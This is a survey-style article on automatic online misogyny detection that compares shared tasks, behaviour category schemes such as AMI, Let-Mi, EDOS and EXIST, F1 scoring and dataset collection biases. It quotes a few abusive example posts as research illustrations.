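# Detecting online misogyny automatically: flagging posts and sorting them by type of behaviour

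## The two tasks and the ideas behind them

Automatic misogyny detection uses software to find online posts that express hatred of women or prejudice against them. It belongs to natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and most of the research dates from 2018 or later. Platforms and researchers use it to moderate, monitor and study more abuse than human readers could manage. *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)* (Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, 2018) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 11% of women and 5% of men reported online harassment because of their gender. Some women respond by censoring themselves or leaving a platform. *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny* (Guest, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) gives this "silencing effect" as one reason for the research.

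The software has two tasks. Binary identification means deciding whether a post is misogynistic, and a system that does this is a detector. Behaviour categorisation means deciding which kind or kinds of misogynistic behaviour the post shows, and a system that does this is a categoriser. In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) argue for more specific labels because a detector's "yes" gives moderators little information to act on and users whose posts are removed little basis for an appeal.

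### One post through both tasks

Take an invented post: "Women can't read maps, so leave the route to the men."

A detector takes this text and returns yes or no. Under most guidelines the right answer is yes, because the post belittles women as a group, even though it contains no insult or threat. A post can also contain offensive words without being misogynistic. Fersini, Nozza and Rosso give the example of a tweet that calls the footballer Giorgio Chiellini a bitch. The word is gendered and abusive, but the target is a man and the tweet does not attack women.

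A categoriser chooses from a category scheme, a list of behaviours with definitions and rules for applying them. A typical list includes discredit, stereotyping, dominance, derailing, sexual harassment and threats. The first half of the map post repeats a fixed idea about women, so it looks like stereotyping. The second half puts men in charge, which looks like dominance. In a single-label scheme, the annotator (the person who labels the post) must choose one, while a multi-label scheme, like the one Guest and colleagues used, allows both. Mulki and Ghanem (2021) used single labels in *Let-Mi*, a collection of Arabic tweets, and had annotators choose the main behaviour. They later found that when a tweet fit two categories, their system sometimes chose the one the annotators had not, and the scoring counted that as a mistake.

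Researchers often add a third task, deciding whether the target is one woman or women in general. The map post is about women in general, while "You can't read a map, Anna, leave it to the men" is aimed at one woman. Fersini, Nozza and Rosso call an individual target "active" and a general one "passive". Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, use "individual" and "generic".

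Datasets link the two main tasks in different ways. Mulki and Ghanem had annotators label each tweet once, with one of seven categories or "none", and then merged the seven to get the yes-or-no labels. In their later competition (*ArMI at FIRE 2021*, Mulki and Ghanem, 2021), the categoriser also received every tweet and could label a tweet "none", so it had to detect misogyny as well as classify it. Kirk and colleagues gave categorisers only the posts that annotators had already judged sexist.

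### Misogyny and sexism

Research in this area usually defines misogyny as hatred of or contempt for women, as Mulki and Ghanem do. Kirk and colleagues chose the word sexism for their dataset because they wanted a broader term. They define sexist content as any abuse, implicit or explicit, directed at women because of their gender, or because of gender combined with another identity, as with abuse of Black women or Muslim women. This includes subtle prejudice that a definition based on hatred would exclude, such as benevolent sexism, which is prejudice in the form of a compliment. One of their examples describes women as delicate flowers who need to be cherished.

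A 2017 dataset by Akshita Jha and Radhika Mamidi contains 712 benevolently sexist tweets and 2,254 hostile ones, according to Guest and colleagues. Jha and Mamidi found the benevolent tweets by searching for phrases such as "smart for a girl" and took the hostile ones from an existing collection, so the ratio reflects how they gathered the tweets more than how common each kind is on Twitter.

Philosophers distinguish sexism from misogyny differently. *Divided by discipline* (Dutta, Banducci and Camargo, 2024) starts from Kate Manne's 2017 account, which separates the two by function. Sexism justifies a patriarchal order, mostly by appealing to supposedly natural differences between men and women, while misogyny enforces that order by policing women's conduct. On this account, the map post is sexist because it offers a reason for leaving men in charge. A wave of abuse against a woman who objected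 to the post would be misogyny, whatever the abusers felt. Louise Richardson-Self draws a related distinction between sexist speech, which can oppress without overt violence, and misogynistic speech, which often has the features of hate speech.

The datasets reflect little of this. Dutta and colleagues reviewed research from 2012 to 2022 and found no agreed definition of sexism or misogyny. Some computational papers treat the words as synonyms, others treat misogyny as an extreme form of sexism, and many use them interchangeably even after acknowledging a difference.

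The name on a dataset is therefore a poor guide to what is in it. The misogyny scheme of Fersini, Nozza and Rosso has a category for stereotypes, which require no hatred. Guest and colleagues, who also label misogyny, count "Girls love your money more than you" as implicit misogyny, which is hostility or prejudice towards women without slurs or open insult. Kirk and colleagues count rape threats as sexism. The two labels overlap enough that it makes sense to compare results across them, provided one remembers that their boundaries differ most for subtle cases like the map post, and that a dataset full of such cases is a harder test than one full of slurs.

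### How a system learns and how researchers score it

Nearly all of these systems learn from examples. Annotators label a few thousand posts, and researchers split them into a training set, which the system learns from, and a test set, which they hold back. The score depends only on how well the system's answers match the annotators' labels on the test set, so any errors or disagreements among the annotators affect it.

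Early systems counted words or short runs of letters and learned which counts went with which label. Most later systems are fine-tuned encoders. An encoder such as BERT is a neural network that has already processed a very large amount of unlabelled text and can turn a sentence into a list of numbers reflecting its words in context. To fine-tune it, researchers add a small output layer that converts those numbers into a probability for each class, then train the whole network further on the labelled posts. Mulki and Ghanem did this with AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT.

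Researchers can instead prompt a large generative language model, of the kind behind chatbots, by giving it the categories and a post and asking which category applies. The prompt may include a few worked examples, but the model gets no further training. Researchers still need labelled posts to check the answers. In the 2023 competition that Kirk and colleagues ran, over 90% of the participants fine-tuned a model on the task's own posts and about 5% used prompts. The team that won the four-category task combined elements of both methods by using the labelled posts to tune a prompt for Google's language model PaLM.

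The simplest score is accuracy, the share of posts that a system labels correctly. It is misleading when one class is much larger than the rest. If 90 posts in 100 are harmless, a program that labels every post harmless is 90% accurate but finds none of the other 10. Guest and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.93 for binary identification on their Reddit posts, but an F1 of only 0.43.

F1 combines two other measures, which Basile and colleagues set out for their own competition. For any one class:

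- precision = posts correctly given the label ÷ all posts given the label
- recall = posts correctly given the label ÷ all posts that should have it
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Low precision means false alarms and low recall means missed posts. F1 is high only when both are high. Suppose that a categoriser sorts 100 misogynistic posts into three categories, with these invented results:

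| Category | Posts with this true label | Posts the system gave it | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discredit | 80 | 90 | 78 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Stereotyping | 15 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Dominance | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

In the stereotyping row, the system used the label 8 times and was right 6 times, so precision is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. There were 15 stereotyping posts, so recall is 6 ÷ 15 = 0.40. Together these give an F1 of 0.52. Across all three rows, the system labelled 85 posts correctly, an accuracy of 0.85.

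Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 column, (0.92 + 0.52 + 0.29) ÷ 3, or about 0.58. It is used because it gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. A program that called every post discredit would still have an accuracy of 0.80, but its macro-F1 would drop to 0.30. However, a few posts can change the result considerably. If the system had labelled one more of the five dominance posts correctly, instead of calling it discredit, its macro-F1 would have risen from 0.58 to 0.65.

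### Shared tasks and the history of the field

Much of the evidence comes from shared tasks, which are open research competitions. The organisers publish a labelled training set, then release unlabelled test posts some weeks or months later. Teams submit their systems' answers, which the organisers score and rank. In the 2018 Evalita competition, each team received 4,000 training tweets and 1,000 test tweets per language and could submit up to three sets of answers per language. The organisers also entered a simple word-counting system as a baseline, to show whether more sophisticated methods performed better.

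Because both tasks used the same posts, Kirk and colleagues released the test posts for binary identification before those for categorisation. The categorisation batch contained only sexist posts, so releasing it earlier would have given away answers to the first task.

Sarah Hewitt and colleagues sorted misogynistic tweets by hand in 2016. Anzovino, Fersini and Rosso (2018), in *Automatic Identification and Classification of Misogynistic Language on Twitter*, made the first attempt to do this automatically, using 4,454 tweets and five categories drawn from Bailey Poland's book *Haters*. Their data was used in the first shared tasks on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI). The Spanish and English edition, described in Fersini, Rosso and Anzovino (2018), *Overview of the task on automatic misogyny identification at IberEval 2018*, drew 11 teams, and an Italian and English edition followed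 at Evalita the same year. HatEval, the 2019 competition organised by Basile and colleagues, covered hate speech against women and immigrants and replaced the behaviour categories with questions about the target and aggressiveness. When AMI returned in 2020, in Italian only, Fersini, Nozza and Rosso (2020), in *AMI @ EVALITA2020*, also replaced the categories with aggressiveness and added a test for bias against harmless sentences containing words such as "wife".

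Categorisation returned in 2021 with Let-Mi, a dataset of 6,550 tweets in Levantine Arabic, all replies to women journalists covering the 2019 protests in Lebanon. It added a new category, damning, for prayers that God will harm a woman. ArMI, the first shared task on misogyny in Arabic, included other dialects and expanded the data to 9,833 tweets. EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism), a 2023 competition by Kirk and colleagues, used 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab with three levels of labels: sexist or not, four categories, and eleven subtypes. EXIST, a series on sexism in social networks, has run from 2021 to 2026 and has moved from plain text to annotators' disagreements, memes and videos.

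### The gap between the two tasks

Wherever researchers have run both tasks on the same posts, systems have scored much higher on binary identification than on categorisation. On Let-Mi, the best single-task detector reached a macro-F1 of 0.88 and the best categoriser 0.43. In EDOS, the best scores were 0.87 for labelling posts as sexist or not, 0.73 for the four categories and 0.56 for the eleven subtypes.

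Some drop is unsurprising, since it is easier to make a mistake when choosing among eight answers than between two. But the number of answers cannot fully explain the drop, because the best system on Mulki and Ghanem's target task, which had three possible answers, scored 0.83, close to the binary result.

Fersini, Nozza and Rosso argued in their 2018 overview that the categories were to blame, because the wording of different behaviours overlaps so much that choosing between them is highly subjective for annotators and therefore for systems. A shortage of examples may also contribute. In Let-Mi, only 17 tweets are labelled sexual harassment, and no more than three or four of those can have been in the test set, yet macro-F1 gives that class the same weight as discredit, which has 2,327 tweets. Kirk and colleagues said they could not tell how much of the confusion in their results came from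 real similarity between categories and how much from the unequal class sizes. More posts would help a category that is merely rare, but neither more posts nor a larger model will produce a single right answer if two careful readers cannot agree whether the map post is stereotyping or dominance.

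## Choosing the behaviour categories

Several of the best-known category schemes descend from the list that Anzovino, Fersini and Rosso drew from Poland's book. In their 2018 overview, Fersini, Nozza and Rosso define its five categories roughly as follows:

- Discredit: slurs against women "with no other larger intention".
- Stereotype and objectification: a fixed, oversimplified idea of women, or comments that judge women's looks against narrow standards.
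- Dominance: the claim that men are superior to women.
- Derailing: excuses for the abuse of women that deny men's responsibility, or attempts to steer women's conversations towards something men find more comfortable.
- Sexual harassment and threats of violence: sexual advances, requests for sexual favours, and threats meant to assert power over women by force.

Two of the five categories combine two behaviours each. One covers stereotypes and objectification, and the other covers harassment and threats. The overview gives separate examples for all four behaviours, but annotators had one label for each pair.

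Mulki and Ghanem kept most of this wording for Let-Mi and reused their version in ArMI. They separated sexual harassment from threats of violence, and they widened dominance to include posts that "preserve male control over women". They also added a seventh category, damning, for prayers asking God to curse a woman or make her ill, disabled or dead. Their example, in translation, begins "May God curse and burn you" and goes on to wish the woman brain cancer.

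In *Annotating Online Misogyny*, Zeinert, Inie and Derczynski (2021) adapted the same list for Danish posts from Twitter, Facebook and Reddit. They dropped derailing because they found no examples of it, and added benevolent sexism and neosexism, a term from social psychology for the belief that women already have equality. Neosexist posts deny that discrimination exists, resent complaints about it, or resent "special" favours for women. In one Danish example, the writer asks for research showing that childbirth is the reason mothers miss promotions.

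### Schemes with a different structure

Kirk and colleagues organised the EDOS scheme in levels, with subtypes under each of the four categories:

- Threats, plans to harm and incitement: threats of harm; incitement and encouragement of harm.
- Derogation: descriptive attacks, such as negative generalisations about women's abilities or morals; aggressive and emotive attacks, such as statements of hatred; dehumanising attacks and overt sexual objectification.
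- Animosity: casual use of gendered slurs; claims about natural gender differences, and stereotypes; backhanded compliments; condescending explanations or unwelcome advice.
- Prejudiced discussion: support for the mistreatment of individual women; support for systemic discrimination against women as a group.

The main difference between derogation and animosity is tone. Derogation is explicit, while animosity is implicit or subtle.

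The EXIST categories date from the first competition in the series. *Overview of EXIST 2021* (Rodríguez-Sánchez, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2021) based them on which aspect of women a post undermines, and two experts in gender issues from the University of Barcelona revised them. "Ideological and inequality" covers posts that discredit feminism, deny inequality or present men as the victims. "Stereotyping and dominance" covers false ideas about which roles and tasks suit women, and claims of male superiority. Objectification is a separate category. "Sexual violence" includes sexual suggestions and requests as well as talk of assault, and "misogyny and non-sexual violence" covers hatred and other violence.

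Guest and colleagues also used levels. Below the split between misogynistic and non-misogynistic posts, they have four misogynistic categories, most of them with finer divisions:

- Misogynistic pejoratives: words that disparage women. These include slang such as "Stacy", a name for an attractive and unattainable woman on incel forums, where men express hostility to women over their own lack of sexual relationships.
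- Misogynistic treatment: talk of how women are or should be treated. It ranges from threats to "disrespectful actions", such as controlling or manipulating a woman, or describing her as a sexual conquest.
- Misogynistic derogation: demeaning judgements of women's intellect, morals, bodies or sexuality.
- Gendered personal attacks: misogynistic insults aimed at a particular person. Annotators also record that person's gender, because men can be targets too.

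The table below gives the nearest equivalents, judging by the definitions and examples. A dash means that a scheme has no category meant for that behaviour.

| Behaviour | AMI | Let-Mi and ArMI | Zeinert and colleagues | EDOS | EXIST | Guest and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs and insults | Discredit | Discredit | Discredit | Derogation, or animosity if casual | Misogyny and non-sexual violence | Pejoratives; personal attacks |
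| Fixed ideas about women | Stereotype and objectification | Stereotyping and objectification | Stereotype and objectification | Derogation if openly negative, otherwise animosity | Stereotyping and dominance | Derogation |
| Reducing women to their bodies | Stereotype and objectification | Stereotyping and objectification | Stereotype and objectification | Derogation | Objectification | Treatment; derogation |
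| Male superiority or control | Dominance | Dominance | Dominance | Derogation; prejudiced discussion | Stereotyping and dominance | Treatment; derogation |
| Excusing abuse or denying inequality | Derailing | Derailing | Neosexism | Prejudiced discussion | Ideological and inequality | – |
| Sexual advances and harassment | Sexual harassment and threats | Sexual harassment | Sexual harassment and threats | – | Sexual violence | – |
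| Threats of violence | Sexual harassment and threats | Threat of violence | Sexual harassment and threats | Threats, plans to harm and incitement | Sexual violence, or misogyny and non-sexual violence | Treatment |
| Prayers for harm | – | Damning | – | – | – | – |
| Belittling compliments | – | – | Benevolent sexism | Animosity | Stereotyping and dominance | – |

Few of these matches are exact. For example, derailing and neosexism share a row because both can excuse the mistreatment of women, but a writer who says that women have already achieved equality is not necessarily excusing any particular abuse.

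The categories are hard to match up partly because they depend on different features of a post. Stereotyping depends on what the writer claims about women, threats and damning on what the writer is doing, and pejoratives on which words the writer uses. Derogation and animosity differ largely in tone. A single sentence can contain a stereotype, a slur and a threat, so categories based on different features overlap however carefully researchers define each one.

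### Starting from theory or from posts

Researchers can base their categories on existing theory or on the posts they have collected. In their review of earlier work, Kirk and colleagues give the theory-based example of Jha and Mamidi, who took three types of sexism (paternalism, gender differentiation and heterosexuality) from a psychological account of benevolent sexism. Pulkit Parikh and colleagues worked from the accounts of women who had been targeted, which they took from the Everyday Sexism Project, a public catalogue of such experiences. They ended up with 23 categories, including discrimination related to menstruation and motherhood.

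Taking categories from theory can give different datasets a common vocabulary. Zeinert and colleagues complain that researchers often invent classes to suit each new dataset, which makes scores hard to compare. But some categories taken from theory hardly ever occur in the data. Derailing was absent from the Danish posts, and in the Italian training data for AMI it accounted for only 24 of 1,828 misogynistic tweets, too few for a system to learn much from.

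Most of the later schemes combine the two approaches. Guest and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues, and Zeinert and colleagues drafted categories from the literature and then revised them against real posts. The most useful addition to the Danish dataset was neosexism, which Zeinert and colleagues added before annotation began, after reading about sexism in Denmark. It became the largest category by far, with about 1,300 posts against about 300 for discredit. They suggest that annotators using earlier schemes might not have counted such posts as misogyny.

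A new category can therefore also change which posts are flagged as misogynous. A more debatable case is *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (Strathern and Pfeffer, 2022), which takes eleven classes from the literature and applies them to tweets mentioning the actress Amber Heard, who had accused her then husband, Johnny Depp, of domestic violence. Four classes are explicit, such as personal insults and calls for action or violence. Seven are implicit, and five of those, including scepticism and "denying credibility", come from a study of Facebook reactions to Heard's own allegations, so the scheme suits its subject closely. But one of its examples of misogyny is a tweet that simply calls Heard the perpetrator and not the victim. Disbelief of women who report abuse is a real form of misogyny, but a person could also hold that view of this one dispute without any prejudice against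 women, and the tweet alone does not show which is the case.

Researchers can also define misogyny more narrowly. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, published in 2026, has three labels: misogyny, stereotyping and neutral. Stereotyping is separate because it lacks overt hostility. The earlier example post, which said that women can't read maps, would count as misogynistic under AMI but only as stereotyping in the Polish data. A detector that had learned one dataset's labels perfectly would therefore still get the post wrong on the other.

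### Wording, intent and effect

Kirk and colleagues chose not to sort posts by the writer's motive or by the effect on the woman who reads them. They argue that intent is hard to judge, especially without context, and that the harm varies too much from case to case. Their annotators saw each comment without the thread around it, so they had little evidence of motive or effect.

The AMI definitions depend much more on intent. To label a tweet discredit, an annotator has to decide that the writer had no larger aim, and one form of derailing is an "attempt" to disrupt a conversation. EDOS also relies on intent to some extent. Its subtype for casual slurs covers gendered insults that the writer did not use "to intentionally attack women", such as "Stop being such a little bitch", while insults meant as attacks on women belong under derogation. The same word can fall in either category, so the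 annotator has to infer the writer's purpose from a sentence or two.

EXIST (2025) treats intent as a separate task. Annotators mark whether the writer is being sexist directly, reporting a sexist experience, or describing sexism in order to condemn it. EXIST needs this distinction because its definition of a sexist post includes reports and criticism of sexism. In one example, a woman describes waking on the subway to find the hand of the man beside her on her leg. Under the behaviour categories alone, her account could receive the same label as a message from a harasser. With a separate task, a mistake about the writer's purpose need not change the behaviour category, though intent is no easier to judge.

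Guest and colleagues instead classed posts that oppose misogyny as non-misogynistic. They put them in a category called counter speech, for comments that challenge earlier abuse in the same thread. Their annotators read the threads in order, so they could see what each comment was answering.

### One label or several

A single label per post is easier to apply and score. Zeinert and colleagues rejected overlapping labels like the 23 from Parikh and colleagues because they thought annotators would find them hard to understand and use. Kirk and colleagues wanted the EDOS subtypes to be mutually exclusive and, together, to cover all sexist content.

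When annotators can give each post only one label, they need a rule for posts that show two behaviours. In some schemes, they choose the most important one. Zeinert and colleagues asked for the "determining" label, and *ALTO* (2026), a corpus of gender-based online abuse from Africa and the Levant, uses the "dominant behavior". These instructions require annotators to rank the behaviours but give no criteria for doing so. One annotator may choose the most harmful behaviour and another the one that takes up the most words.

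A more specific rule can help. Zeinert and colleagues define dominance as a claim of male superiority made "without using a stereotypical picture". By that rule the map post is stereotyping, because its case for male leadership depends on a stereotype about women and maps. EXIST treats stereotyping and dominance as one category, so the question does not arise. Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues give driving as an example of a task that posts in this category call unsuitable for women. Merging the two makes the annotator's choice easier, but the label no longer shows whether a post claims that men are superior or only that women are bad at something.

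A single label can leave out part of a post's abuse. In one tweet from Let-Mi, as translated by Mulki and Ghanem, the writer says that a woman should take care of her Botox and abandon politics, and then adds "Damn her soul!" Two annotators chose stereotyping and the third chose damning. Each label fits part of the tweet, but the majority vote made it stereotyping, so the final label doesn't cover the curse.

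Multi-label schemes let annotators assign a post to more than one category. Guest and colleagues also had annotators highlight the words that justified each label, which matters most for long posts. EXIST allowed only one category per post in 2021, but several by 2025. Overlap is common. In Strathern and Pfeffer's data, 3,331 misogynistic tweets have about 7,260 class labels, or roughly 2.2 each. The implicit classes appeared more often alongside explicit abuse than alongside one another, so under a single-label rule, annotators would probably have recorded only the explicit abuse in many of these tweets.

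Allowing several labels does not make the definitions clearer, however. Annotators no longer have to choose between stereotyping and dominance, but they still have to decide whether each applies, and one annotator may add a label that another leaves out. Strathern and Pfeffer acknowledge that with eleven overlapping classes, annotators will seldom choose identical sets of labels. They report agreement only for the broader groups of explicit, implicit and other.

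### The leftover category

A scheme needs a category for posts that are plainly misogynistic but fit none of the specific categories. In AMI and Let-Mi, this category is discredit. The phrase "no other larger intention" in its definition limits it to slurs that are not also a threat, a stereotype or a claim of superiority. Having this category ensures that every misogynistic post gets a label, and annotators can sensibly rule out the other categories first.

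The drawback of a leftover category is that it tends to become the biggest. Discredit, which fills that role, accounts for 57% of the misogynistic tweets in AMI's English training data and 74% of those in Let-Mi. It is also the least informative label for a moderator, who learns only that the post insults a woman.

More detailed schemes also have catch-all categories. Guest and colleagues divided derogation into intellectual inferiority, moral inferiority, sexual and physical limitations, and "other". Of the 285 derogation labels, 79 were "other", more than for intellectual inferiority and sexual and physical limitations combined. In EXIST, "misogyny and non-sexual violence" also seems to be a catch-all. Its definition refers to hatred and violence, but one of the examples on the EXIST site is only a statement that some women are toxic and drain everyone around them.

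### Shared categories and local ones

Damning is the clearest case of a category made for one language and culture. Mulki and Ghanem describe it as the Arabic version of cursing. It was common enough in Let-Mi to justify a separate label, with 256 tweets compared with 175 for threats of violence. Without this label, annotators would have had to treat a prayer for a woman's death as an insult or a threat. Neither quite fits, because the writer wishes for serious harm but does not threaten to cause it.

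Shared categories are useful, especially for languages with little labelled text. Zeinert and colleagues point out that when two datasets use similar labels, a system can learn from one language and apply some of what it learned to another. They kept a common core of categories and added local ones where the posts required them.

It is often hard to tell which categories are local. Zeinert and colleagues could not say whether neosexism was typical of Danish or of online discussion generally. EXIST, which covers English and Spanish, and EDOS have similar categories, which suggests that neosexism is not peculiar to Denmark. The idea behind damning may also apply in other languages. English speakers also wish illness and death on women, and one AMI example, addressed to a woman, includes the words "you should die", though without a prayer. *ALTO* includes Levantine posts, but its category for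 threats and incitement covers expressing a desire to harm someone, which could include many of the tweets labelled as damning in Let-Mi. Perhaps a category for wishing harm on a woman would work in more languages than one that requires a prayer, but it would remove the religious element that Mulki and Ghanem found distinctive in these tweets.

Even a scheme that seems universal is shaped by culture. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions and labels mainly reflect Western, English-speaking views, and that people may legitimately disagree about where sexism begins.

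### Where the definitions blur

Some of the difficulty comes from inconsistent wording within a single scheme. In the ArMI overview, Mulki and Ghanem describe damning as "cursing content" in the task description, but their annotation guidelines require a prayer for harm to women. In English, "cursing" can mean either swearing or calling down harm, so a reader with only the task description might put an ordinary swear word under damning, when the guidelines would put it under discredit. The task description also omits the condition that discredit has no larger intention, so its definition of discredit as slurs and offensive language against women would fit many tweets that also contain a threat.

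Separating harassment from threats causes a different problem, because a rape threat fits both definitions. The definition of harassment mentions sexual advances, requests for favours and harassment of a sexual nature, while the definition of threats mentions physical violence used to silence women. Let-Mi's example of sexual harassment is a rape threat against a journalist, but the AMI overview uses a rape threat as its example of a threat of violence. The overlap made no difference in AMI, where harassment and threats shared a label. Let-Mi separated them, so annotators had to choose. So few tweets have the harassment label that a handful of rape threats could change most of what a system learns about that category.

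The Danish codebook by Zeinert and colleagues gives the phrase "hysterical bitches" on its own as an example of stereotype and objectification. Almost the same phrase, in a longer sentence about a television presenter and Trump supporters, is an example of discredit. Both choices are defensible, since "hysterical" is an old stereotype about women and the phrase is also a plain insult, but the examples don't give annotators a rule for choosing between the two categories.

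EDOS has a similar overlap, though its subtypes are meant to be mutually exclusive. Its definition of incitement includes language that tries to convince another person that harming women is justified. Prejudiced discussion includes support for mistreating individual women, which also covers attempts to justify the mistreatment. The examples help somewhat, since a comment that rape would put a woman in her place is incitement, while one that blames women's clothing for rape is prejudiced discussion. But a comment that a particular woman deserved a beating could go in either, and the choice matters because a platform would probably treat incitement as more urgent.

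### One post in three schemes

In an invented example, someone replies to a woman journalist, "You've done enough reporting for one day. Go home and cook something nice." The reply contains no slur or threat, and its tone is almost friendly.

Under AMI, a post telling a woman that she belongs in the kitchen would probably be labelled stereotype and objectification. The overview from Fersini, Nozza and Rosso illustrates stereotype with a tweet containing the hashtag #gobacktothekitchen, and the Danish codebook illustrates it with a post telling someone that she belongs in the kitchen or the laundry cellar.

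Misogynistic treatment is the best fit under the scheme of Guest and colleagues, because the reply tells the journalist what to do with her time and "controlling" is one of the disrespectful actions in that category. Derogation is a weaker match because the reply doesn't directly judge her intelligence or morals. An annotator could still add it for the implied view of women's work, since the scheme allows both.

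In EDOS, the reply would probably count as animosity, because the sexism is implicit. The subtype is harder to choose because the reply relies on a gender stereotype but also gives a professional woman patronising advice about her own work, and EDOS has a subtype for each.

The schemes would differ more if the reply ended "Go home and cook, you silly cow." In AMI it would still be a stereotype, because the discredit category is only for slurs with no larger intention. Guest and colleagues' annotators could keep the misogynistic treatment label and add another for the insult. In EDOS, the insult could move the whole post from animosity to derogation.

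Each of these labels is correct under its own scheme. Researchers who want more training examples cannot simply combine the datasets, because they would be training a system on several different labels for the same post. They would first have to map one scheme to another, and for many posts the category name alone is not enough to do that. An EDOS post labelled animosity might be a stereotype, a casual slur or a compliment, and someone would have to reread it to find out.

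## Collecting posts

Researchers have to find posts before annotators can sort them into categories, and a random sample contains very little misogyny. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 240,000 random tweets in eight languages from a single day in September 2022, and annotators found only 706 that met Twitter's definition of hate speech. In English there were 58 in 30,000, or 0.19%. Three people read each tweet, so finding those 58 took 90,000 judgements, and only some of the 58 attacked women. Gender was the second most common target, after race, ethnicity and national origin.

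The rate depends on the definition. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled tweets from the same day but also counted hatred of political groups, and found a rate of 0.4% for English. Neither figure is meant to include mild stereotypes like the map post, so a broader definition would probably give a higher rate. Kirk and colleagues cite estimates that abuse of all kinds may be as little as 0.1% or 1% of posts.

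Individual categories are rarer still. In Let-Mi, 38 of the 3,162 misogynistic tweets, or about 1.2%, have the dominance label. If one post in 1,000 is misogynistic and the same share of those posts show dominance, researchers would have to label more than 8 million random posts to find 100 examples of it.

Researchers search for posts where they expect to find abuse. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data*, reviewed 63 datasets and judged nearly all of them "radically unrepresentative" of what people post.

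### Keywords, accounts and hashtags

For AMI in 2018, Fersini, Nozza and Rosso collected tweets in three ways. They searched Twitter for words such as "bitch" and "whore". They monitored the accounts of likely victims, including well-known feminists and women targeted in Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world. They also downloaded the past tweets of users whose profiles declared a hatred of women. They then chose tweets from this pool by searching for combinations of keywords, so even tweets from the monitored accounts had to contain words the organisers had thought of.

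Keyword searches miss hostility expressed in ordinary words. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes a collection made without a list of hate words. For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a word from a standard list, the collection had about 15 that contained none. The true proportion could be different, since the collection was not a random sample.

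Searching for slurs also brings in a lot of harmless swearing. Yin and Zubiaga (2022) compared three datasets in *Hidden behind the obvious* and found that the more a dataset relied on keywords, the smaller the share of its offensive posts that were abusive. Basile and colleagues used the same three kinds of source for HatEval, and "bitch" and "hoe" were among the most common keywords in the tweets they collected. Only about 10% of the tweets they annotated were hateful. They raised that to about 42% by keeping a larger share of the hateful tweets than of the rest.

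Collecting replies to chosen women avoids the need for a list of slurs. For Let-Mi, Mulki and Ghanem downloaded 77,856 replies to seven Lebanese journalists over two weeks in 2019. They removed retweets, duplicates, tweets in other dialects and tweets consisting only of hashtags. They also removed any reply that mentioned another account, to be sure the journalist was the person addressed. That left 6,603 replies, of which 4,677 (71%) came from one journalist's timeline. Her name is the most frequent word in the tweets labelled as threats of violence. A system trained on this data could learn to associate her name with threats, which would not help protect anyone else.

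The small categories are especially vulnerable to this. The most common words in the 38 dominance tweets include "al-Sayyid" (an honorific for a man), "more honest" and "his slippers". Many of these tweets probably compare the journalist unfavourably with a particular male leader, so they are a very narrow sample of the ways people claim that men are superior.

Searching by hashtag introduces a different bias. For ArMI, Mulki and Ghanem added tweets they found through phrases such as "Women are grumpy", "Girls' hormones" and "Go to kitchen", along with tweets from self-described misogynists. Many of the phrases are stereotypes, so the choice of search terms affected which categories the dataset would contain. They removed the hash sign from each hashtag but kept the words, so the phrase used to find a tweet could stay in the text as a clue to its label.

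Merging the two collections may have made dialect another clue to whether a tweet is labelled misogynistic. The published totals imply that ArMI added 3,283 tweets to Let-Mi's 6,550, and that 87% of the added tweets are misogynistic, compared with 48% of Let-Mi's. The added tweets include Gulf and Egyptian Arabic, while Let-Mi is entirely Levantine. A detector could therefore gain some accuracy just by recognising the dialect.

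### Communities and mixed methods

Researchers can also collect posts from forums known for hostility to women. For the Reddit half of EDOS, Kirk and colleagues listed 81 such forums and kept the 24 with at least 100,000 comments, so that the language of small groups would not dominate. They randomly sampled 250,000 comments from each of four communities: incels, men's rights activists, pick-up artists and Men Going Their Own Way, a movement of men who believe women and feminism have corrupted society. For the other half, they randomly sampled a million posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right.

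From each of these two pools they chose 10,000 posts for labelling, using six methods:

- 1,000 posts with a sexist keyword.
- 1,000 with a sexist keyword and a word such as "she" or "girl".
- 1,000 spread evenly across the range of toxicity scores from Perspective, a Google tool that rates how abusive a comment is.
- 1,000 spread in the same way across the scores of a sexism detector that they had trained on seven earlier datasets.
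- 1,000 on which Perspective and their own detector gave very different scores.
- 5,000 chosen by combining words about women with other Perspective scores, such as the one for attacks on identity.

The third and fourth methods include posts that existing tools rate as harmless, where subtle sexism is most likely to go unnoticed. But half the posts came from the last method, so the dataset still depends heavily on one tool and a word list. The communities also have their own jargon. The ten best EDOS systems all wrongly flagged some matter-of-fact descriptions of groups such as Men Going Their Own Way, perhaps because their names so often appear in sexist comments.

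In the finished dataset, 24% of posts are sexist. Some subtypes remained scarce in the training set, which has 47 examples of condescending explanations or advice, 56 of threats of harm and 64 of backhanded compliments, compared with 717 of descriptive attacks. Kirk and colleagues chose not to even these out, because some kinds of sexism are in fact rarer. That is reasonable, but the six methods had already altered the proportions, so the class sizes don't show how common each kind is online.

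### What a system learns from the collection

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) most clearly shows how the topics of collected posts can bias a classifier. It examines a popular 2016 dataset by Waseem and Hovy, in which many of the sexist tweets are about women as football commentators. A classifier trained on this dataset flagged 70% of 500 new tweets mentioning football or sport as abusive, although at most 5% were. Removing 25 topic words from the original dataset lowered the classifier's F1 on that dataset from 80.5 to 74.7.

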